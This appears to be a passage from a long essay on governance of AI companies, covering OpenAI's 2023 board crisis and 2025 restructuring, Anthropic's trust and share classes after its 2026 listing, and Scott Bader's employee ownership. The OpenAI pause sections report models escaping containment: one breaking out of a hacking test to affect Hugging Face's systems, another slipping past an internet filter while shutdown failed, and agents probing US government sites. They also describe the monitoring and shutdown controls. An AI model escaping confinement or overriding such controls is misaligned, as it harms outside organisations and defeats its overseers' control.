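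Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella said that week. The board could close OpenAI, but if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same research there. Closing the company might therefore have moved nearly all of its work to Microsoft instead of stopping it.

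According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That was true in principle, because OpenAI's duty was to humanity and not to its own survival, but destroying it would have moved most of its researchers to a company whose directors answer to stockholders.

### Did the board just prepare badly?

Sutskever himself blamed the board's inexperience. He testified that it had rushed the process, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal. The directors had no plan to reassure investors. The first interim chief executive turned against their decision within two days, and the second reportedly threatened to leave unless the board documented its reasons. The directors had a 52-page memo and four days to explain themselves, yet gave the staff no concrete example of dishonesty.

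Toner has defended the secrecy, saying the directors were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. To prepare properly, they would have had to confide in Microsoft and senior managers, the people most likely to warn him. This is a good reason for keeping quiet before the dismissal, but it does not explain why the directors stayed silent afterwards.

With better preparation, the directors could have explained the dismissal and perhaps kept some of the staff, but they would still have needed Microsoft's money and computers. They could probably have won only by persuading Nadella to accept Altman's removal, which may have been possible. The board's most important legal power therefore depended in practice on the consent of an investor who was not supposed to have any control. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that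 companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments need to regulate them.

Dismissing the chief executive also threatened every employee's shares and every investor's money. A power to hold back a single model would have given far fewer people a reason to fight the board.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could cut a later investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

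In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control in return for shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had to accept the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' returns. The foundation can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, regardless of the size of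 its stake.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set several conditions, and California's, Rob Bonta, negotiated similar ones:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' profits.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can order protective measures, including a halt to a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
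- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

Bonta also obtained promises that OpenAI would stay in California and reduce risks to teenagers.

The first condition is stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations. A director who wants to delay a dangerous model no longer has to weigh the lost sales. But the directors will usually decide whether a dispute is about safety, and managers can present almost any delay as a commercial question.

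The committee has a veto, which the leaders of OpenAI's old Superalignment team never had. Using it would be far less disruptive than dismissing Altman.

The two boards overlap heavily, though. Apart from Kolter, the same people, including Altman, initially sat on both. The attorneys general required only that, within a year, a second foundation director not sit on the company's board. The foundation also depends on OpenAI's share price. At the 2025 valuation, a 10 percent fall would cost it $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has pledged to spend on health and on protection against AI's risks. By halting an important release, the committee could reduce the money available for the foundation's charitable work.

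The foundation could legally start another fight like the one in 2023 by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman. OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers, so Microsoft would have less leverage over it. But the foundation would still need the staff, whose shares are worth far more than in 2023. Brockman revealed in court in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

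### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

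Toner and McCauley testified about the 2023 dismissal during the three-week trial of Musk's claims in Oakland. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Under that argument, he had to show that he could not have brought the charitable trust claim before August 2021, more than two years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

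Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge doubted his chances because the timing was a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so for now the attorneys general are the main check on whether the foundation keeps to its mission. They accepted the restructuring on conditions they would have to enforce.

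### The delayed stock listing

Commentators expected the verdict to clear the way for a stock market listing, but OpenAI has put it off. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described Altman as holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public," according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), which says market conditions were not to blame.

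On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also struggling to raise as much private money as it wanted. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When investors showed less interest than it expected, it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion.

A stock market listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake they need to sue would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. The condition that directors put the mission first on safety matters gives them some protection against investors who object to a delay.

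### The pause in August 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of an internal test of its hacking abilities and affected the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Some of this work soon resumed under tighter controls.

On August 18 the company disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave another reason besides the Hugging Face incident. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical," the highest level of hacking ability in the company's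 safety rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required adequate safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and the board's safety committee oversees the decisions. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

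OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping suspicious activity. Automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Because the monitoring continues after training resumes, it could eventually use more computing power than a two-week pause would leave idle.

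### The pause in September

On September 20, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the new 30-minute limit applied to this alert, staff missed it by about two hours.

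OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to start again with more work on the model's behaviour. The public learned of the pause on September 25, the same day OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

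OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28 that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that the same rigour would be hard to reach for AI.

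OpenAI went further on November 18. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their confinement. A central control system must stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the research team has not built its own shutdown. The company said it would pause training or delay a release if a model failed to meet its safety standards, and that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for this reason.

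### Restraint under the new structure

In August, OpenAI reported that pausing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Altman and Brockman later wrote that it had hurt the company competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They proposed common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost. Its existing products kept earning money, since the September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that other companies build on, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping.

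OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. A company whose models break into other organizations' computers can expect lawsuits and angry customers, and the Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face breach. But no law required the pauses, and President Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." A company that cared only about speed could have fixed the security holes while training continued.

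The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether the foundation can restrain the company. OpenAI mentioned neither the foundation nor the safety committee in its August announcement, and its managers appear to have made the decision themselves, as managers of any company could. The committee's express power to halt a release would not have covered the September escape, which happened during training. The committee can also order other safety measures, which might include a pause in training, but the published conditions do not specify this.

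No disagreement between Kolter's committee and Altman has become public. The committee may have influenced both pauses in private, or it may have had nothing to add because management had already acted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee could hold back a model that Altman, the staff and the investors all wanted to release.

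## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and the public listing

OpenAI's foundation can replace every director of the company. At Anthropic, a trust and the seven co-founders share that power, and neither can fill most of the seats without the other's agreement. Outsiders could not read most of the rules until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The stock began trading on November 19, about three years after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. That day Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at Anthropic can say no when profit and safety conflict.

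Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company wanted directors who would balance stockholders' interests against the public's when a decision could affect people far outside the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

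The trust has places for five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. A majority of the trustees appoints new ones after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Three of them carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
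|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all of them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
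| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google together owned about 28 percent of Anthropic after the listing, but their Class N shares give them no say in who runs the company. Chip companies that bought stock alongside the public, including NVIDIA and AMD, also received Class N shares.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but a researcher who leaves in protest for another AI company also loses a vote.

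### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects three directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent before that person can join or leave the board, as Ortutay explains. Stockholders elect the other three in the general vote, where the founders' 50.1 percent is enough to win.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee, but it exempts companies that a single party controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is a co-founder, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The exemption therefore lets a founder help decide who fills one of the trust's seats.

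The founders had less power over the board before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board as it stood in early October.

| Who chooses | Seats before the listing | Seats after |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common stockholders before, the general vote after | 2 | 3 |
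| Investors with preferred stock | 1 | 0 |

Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat on the board, and the founders' votes now decide who fills it. Even before the listing, a voting agreement, then unpublished, may have limited the trust's choice of its four directors.

The trust was also not using all the power it had. Jay Kreps, a director it had appointed, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on a question where Amodei disagreed with them.

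With all seven seats filled, the director who needs both sides' approval has the deciding vote if the other six split evenly. Many start-ups have an independent director in the same position. At Anthropic, this director is likely to be someone both the founders and the trustees trust, and so may be reluctant to side with either in a serious fight.

### The arithmetic of extra votes

Founders who want to keep a majority of the votes usually take shares with several votes each. Suppose the founders own a fraction x of the stock, their shares carry k votes each, and everyone else's carry one. They have a majority as long as:

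x > 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so the founders together own about 10 percent. If their shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one, they would need more than 1/11 of the stock, or 9.1 percent, to hold a majority of votes. Their current stake would put them slightly above that threshold.

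Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave the founders with about 2 percent of the company in total. They would then need more than 49 votes per share to keep their majority. The Class F share avoids this problem because it always carries 50.1 percent of the total votes. For simplicity, the table assumes that all the other stock can vote.

| Founders' share of the stock | Votes at ten per share | Votes with the Class F share |
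|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 52.6% |
| 2% | 16.9% | 51.1% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 50.2% |

According to Lichtenberg, the founders could give away 98 percent of their stock, as in the last row, and keep their say over the Class F share. Selling new stock does not dilute that share's voting power either, because the share gains about 1.004 votes for every new Class A share.

A majority of the founders decides how to cast these votes. If they can't agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders in effect decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. While all seven remain, four of them can cast 50.1 percent of the votes. If only three remained, two could do so, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei.

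Extra votes for founders are common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data that Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed slightly. This helps explain why investors accept so little power, though it doesn't show that founder control improves performance, since the most promising companies can more easily demand it.

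### Who can overrule the trust, and who can enforce its rules

A trust that investors can abolish gives little protection against them. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that the unpublished trust agreement might leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody had intended it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

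The prospectus gave the founders a larger role in overruling the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule it together, and expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

Employees may not be a reliable safeguard, even though many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board, partly because his dismissal threatened the value of their shares. Anthropic's employees may also own stock that would fall if the trustees blocked an important product. The founders would need the employees' votes in a fight with the trustees, and they might well get them.

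Few outsiders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. To do so, a stockholder or group of stockholders must have held at least 10 percent of certain votes for a year, and must keep at least that much until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The voting trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

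If Class A makes up about two-thirds of the company's stock, 10 percent of Class A was worth more than $90 billion at the listing price. Amazon and Google each own more than 10 percent of Anthropic, but their shares have no general vote, so they probably would not count toward the 10 percent. By contrast, $2 million of stock is now enough to sue over the directors' balancing. Investors can therefore challenge a costly restriction far more easily than they can defend the trust that is supposed to protect it.

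The high threshold makes it harder for a hostile investor to harass the trustees with lawsuits. But if the founders and trustees together chose to ignore the agreement, hardly anyone else could stop them, at least in the first year after the listing.

### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which makes the trustees' ordinary powers sound stronger than they are.

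Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help hackers. The company can then delay the model, limit who gets it or keep it from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed catastrophic risks properly and whether its plans for developing or releasing the model are acceptable.

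The trustees have a veto only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already create. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. Executives can use the argument about rivals to excuse almost anything, so it makes sense to require approval from people who don't profit from the sale.

But the chief executive can avoid the veto by arguing that the model is safe enough on its own, whatever rivals do. The two arguments often overlap. Suppose a new model makes it slightly easier to plan a cyberattack. Managers could write that its safeguards make the extra risk acceptable, or that attackers already have similar tools. If they rely mainly on the safeguards, they don't need the trust's approval.

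The veto is also less secure than the trust's right to elect directors, which is in the company's charter. The veto comes from a voluntary policy that Anthropic has revised four times since February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Three possible disputes

If the founders withheld a model because it was too good at hacking, and every other stockholder wanted it released, the founders would win any general vote and could keep their three directors. The investors could sell their shares or sue over how the board balanced interests, but the founders would not have to give in.

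Investors could force the release only by persuading the directors whom the founders do not elect. The trust's three directors and the seventh director could together outvote the founders' side and order the release, or even replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. This seems unlikely, because the trust exists to protect the public from commercial pressure, but the founders' majority of the general vote would not prevent it.

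Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. If the case for release depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the trustees can refuse to approve the risk report. Otherwise they have to work through the board. They can appeal to the three directors they elect, and replace any who disagree, but they still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees cannot remove that person without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority."

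Directors elected by the trust don't have to obey it, because they owe their duties to the company and must make up their own minds. Replacing them takes time, and the company may release the model before the trustees have finished. If the trustees assembled a majority, the founders could try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. The founders would therefore probably win this dispute unless the seventh director or a large part of the staff turned against them.

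Once the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, holders of Class A will decide the general vote and elect three directors. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. If each group includes one of the stockholders' three seats, investors will have to win three elections in a row to replace all three directors, and they would still have only three votes out of seven.

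The trust's own share has no expiry date, so the trustees could become the most powerful people at the company. The nominating committee would probably still have to approve one of their directors, but the founders would no longer control the committee. Restrictions would then depend heavily on trustees who choose their own successors. The trustees would be much harder to remove than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose owner held all the company's shares and found new grounds for removing them. But if the trustees came to see Anthropic as an ordinary business, stockholders could not vote them out.

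Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone outside the trust acquires the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on public benefit, which require them to balance it against profit but let them decide how much weight to give each. A new owner could therefore choose directors who put more weight on profit.

### The listing and the cost of a pause

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. The public offering raised about $81 billion, and a separate sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. Including the extra shares the banks running the sale could buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion. About $2 billion of this went to existing stockholders who sold shares. After fees and expenses, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, about 7 percent above the offer price.

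Some of the money had already been promised. Google bought $10 billion of stock, which reduced the amount Anthropic could later ask it for by $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier commitment. The listing turned promises that depended on future conditions into cash that Anthropic can spend even if it delays a model.

Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that investors assessing an AI company's promise to pause check who has the authority to do it, whether the company can afford it, and what happens to a manager who ignores the rules. On authority, he wants companies to specify in advance what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work restarts. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their reasons before the release. Anthropic names the people who decide, but most of them also run the business, and nobody below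 the board can overrule the chief executive.

Anthropic can easily afford a short pause. Sharma proposes that a company's finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and would have nearly $250 billion with the proceeds. Its contracts required it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, mostly for computing. Ninety days of those payments would come to less than $18 billion, or about 7 percent of its cash. Wages and other running costs would add to this, but revenue from existing models would offset much of it.

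A pause of several years would be much harder. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, more than three times its cash. It ordered the computers because it expects to grow quickly, but the suppliers will expect payment even if it doesn't. Some suppliers can add to the pressure. Google may tie funding to revenue targets. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for computing equipment, at 9 percent interest, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

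Anthropic also gave investors little warning that it might make large sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it. He also says Anthropic does not plan to slow down substantially unless the rest of the industry does too. Investors who expected no such slowdown may be surprised by a long pause, but they would have little power to end it.

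The rules are weakest on what happens to an executive who ignores them. Sharma wants the responsible board committee to hear of any breach promptly and impose clear consequences. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But punishing a chief executive who released a model without the required approval would be up to the full board. If the founders' three directors stood by Amodei, dismissing him would take all four other votes.

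### Criticisms and replies

Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth position was empty. None of the four became known for work in AI safety, although Anthropic lists that subject first among the trust's areas of expertise.

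Defenders can reply that the trustees mainly choose directors, which doesn't require them to test models. Bernanke knows how an institution can act under intense political and financial pressure. Stubbs also sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, so he has experience judging technical dangers. Many specialists in AI safety would be less independent because they work for AI companies or own their stock.

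That is a fair defence of the trust's role in elections, but not of its veto over risk reports. Before approving a report, the trustees have to judge whether Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. They can consult experts, but if they rely on Anthropic's own staff, they will be depending on the company they are meant to check.

The founders' power is a more serious problem. They decide the general vote, will probably control the nominating committee and can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Amodei also votes two charities' shares under irrevocable proxies. Anthropic defends the arrangement in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to KSL. Their record gives this claim some support, since they risked a lot of business in the Pentagon dispute.

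The structure is good at protecting restrictions the founders believe in, but does much less to impose ones they don't want. Their pledge to give away most of their stock weakens the financial temptation but doesn't remove it. At $83 a share, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and the fifth that each may keep was worth about $4 billion. The value of their gifts also depends on the share price, so even a founder who cared only about charity would have reason to want Anthropic to grow.

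Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, argues that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, and that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity. A board that shares this belief could approve almost any product without thinking it had neglected its duty.

Anthropic has tried to answer that objection with its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, which assesses the company's progress towards five goals and ends with comments from the trust. The goals include solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and legally enforceable, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Anthropic plans to publish a new report every year.

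The report gives critics something definite to check, but the company chose the goals and graded itself. Many of the examples in the foreword come from people using Claude, such as health workers who used it to report on an Ebola outbreak and security experts who used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These are real benefits, but Anthropic could list more of them by selling more of its product. They do not show whether it was right to release a particular model when it did.

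The listing answered only the criticism about secrecy, and only partly. On October 7 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and less than three weeks later the company filed it. Gadinis thinks that having to answer investors' questions, as public companies do, could restrain Anthropic as much as its special shares do. Investors may ask more about delayed products than about dangerous ones, but journalists and legislators can use the answers too.

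### Since the listing

No open dispute has yet tested the new structure. Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next models eleven days after the shares began trading, but the trust did not need to force him. The delay shows that a newly listed Anthropic can slow down when its chief executive wants to, but the trustees' power would be tested only if he wanted to go faster than they did.

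Anthropic may also be losing some of the outsiders most likely to notice such a disagreement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the AI safety movement that helped create it. Former allies can still criticize Anthropic in public, but they have no formal say over who sits on its board or its trust. If they bought shares, they would split 49.9 percent of the general vote with the other investors.

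## Ownership by foundations, employees and purpose trusts

Anthropic's trustees share power with founders and investors who own stock and can sell it. Some founders of other companies have given their shares to a body that has no private owners and can't be bought out. A buyer can still offer a high price for the company, but nobody there would get rich by accepting it. There are three main ways to set this up.

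| Form | Who holds the votes | What it can block | What it can't block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation ownership | A foundation, whose board often chooses its own successors | A sale, or directors it doesn't want | A change of mind by the foundation's own board |
| Common ownership | Employees, through a body that holds the shares for present and future staff | A sale, or a change to the constitution | A joint decision by staff and trustees to drop a restriction |
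| Special share | Founders or managers, while an outside body holds one share with a veto | A sale, or a change of purpose | Ordinary decisions about products |

The German search engine Ecosia uses the third form. Since 2018 an outside body, the Purpose Foundation, has held a share that lets it veto a sale of the company but not run it. Such a veto protects a restriction only if the founder has written it into the company's charter. If the charter merely commits the company to helping the environment, managers can launch a harmful product without amending the charter.

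### Scott Bader and weapons

Ernest Bader, a Swiss pacifist, started the chemical company Scott Bader in London in the early 1920s. By the 1960s it was a leading maker of polyester resins, used with glass fibre to make boats and vehicle bodies. Bader became a Quaker in the 1940s, and in 1951 he and his family gave 90 percent of the company to a new charity, the Scott Bader Commonwealth, whose members were the company's employees. According to *Scott Bader* (Pinder, 2011), they gave the rest in 1963, after the members agreed to follow a code of practice based on Bader's religious principles. The historian Anne Sudrow, in *To fit industry to human needs*, quotes his aim of giving staff freedom and dignity "without loss of profitability."

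Employees can apply for membership after a year. They own the company in common, so nobody has a personal stake to sell. At least 60 percent of profit goes to tax and reserves, and at most 20 percent to staff bonuses. The company must also give the charity at least as much as it pays in bonuses.

Scott Bader's current constitution (2022) limits the company's products to uses "beneficial to the community." It excludes "applications used in manufacturing weapons of war" and commits Scott Bader not to support products or services "primarily intended for manufacturing weapons of war." The restriction appears in the articles of both the charity and the company, and Scott Bader's *Members' Guide* (2022) repeats it in the code of practice for all staff.

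These words clearly rule out resin for a missile casing. Resin for an army truck or a naval patrol boat is a harder case, because neither is clearly a weapon. The company's directors have to settle such questions, but there is little public evidence of how they have done so or what orders they have refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much restraint the clause has required. The clause probably costs the company more now, because European governments have sharply increased military spending since 2022.

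The restriction also seems to have become narrower. In 1963 the members reaffirmed their "refusal to take part in preparations for war," which would cover the truck and the patrol boat. Older rules, as summarized in the P2P Foundation's *Scott Bader Commonwealth*, barred selling any of the company's products for the purposes of war. The current text mentions only weapons. But Pinder, a trustee who led the 2010 revision of the constitution, thought the revision had preserved and even strengthened the commitment to pacifism. She may be right about its legal force, since the 1963 phrase comes from a foreword and the current clause binds the directors.

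### Who can remove the clause

Scott Bader's constitution can be amended. The Charity Commission's *Governing document THE SCOTT BADER COMMONWEALTH LIMITED* lists six sets of amendments to the charity's articles between 2003 and 2022. The last major revision took two years of consultation, and Scott Bader (2023) reported that 83 percent of members voted.

Five Guardian Trustees protect the constitution. None of them may work for the company, and the Bader family can nominate one. They can veto anything the directors do that would breach the company's guiding principles, which appear to include the weapons clause. A veto requires at least four trustees to take part and every trustee taking part to agree, so one trustee who favoured a military order could prevent it.

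The Guardians have more power over changes to the constitution. In English company law, a change to a company's articles needs three-quarters of the votes cast. When members vote on the charity's articles, the Guardians together receive as many extra votes as all the members cast. If a fraction *p* of the members vote for a change and the Guardians agree, the share of votes in favour is roughly:

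(1 + p) ÷ 2

Removing the weapons clause requires three-quarters of the votes. If the Guardians vote against removal, at most about half the votes can be in favour, so it fails even if every employee wants it. If the Guardians vote for removal, they need the support of only about half of the voting members, instead of the usual three-quarters.

The company's directors have some say over who the Guardians are, because appointing or removing one requires approval from the company's board, the charity's board and a body elected by employees. However, the Guardians hold five of the nine seats on the charity's board, so the company cannot easily remove them as Magnum did with Ben & Jerry's independent directors.

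Scott Bader's constitution allows its shares to be sold only with the consent of the Guardians, the employees' elected body and the members. The company therefore slightly overstates its protection when it tells customers on its website, "We cannot be bought." The money from a sale would belong to the charity, so none of those who consented would get rich. If the charity closed, its remaining assets would have to go to another charity with similar aims. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1976), a supporter of common ownership cited Scott Bader as one of several enterprises whose rules stopped people from selling off assets to enrich themselves.

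The company had no private owners, but charity law still posed the biggest threat of a sale. In the late 1990s the company was barely profitable, and the Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, expected the trustees to seek the best return on their investment. Pinder writes that this might have forced them to sell the company and invest the money elsewhere. After long negotiations, the commission ruled that the shares were a social investment, so the trustees could keep them to further the charity's purposes.

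### The promises that weakened

Scott Bader's promises about pay and jobs have lasted less well than its weapons clause. In the early 1960s the company limited its highest salary to six times its lowest, but it dropped the fixed ratio in 1989 because it was struggling to recruit senior managers. Under the 1972 code of practice, everyone would share the remaining work in a downturn, even if this meant lower pay for all. By 2007 members promised only to "consider whether circumstances make it desirable or practical."

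The weaker promise mattered in 2024, when Scott Bader cut its workforce from 834 to 800, partly through compulsory redundancies. The Scott Bader Commonwealth's *Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024) report that sales fell by £21 million to £252 million and that the group lost £4.0 million before tax. The company blamed political and economic uncertainty for the fall in sales.

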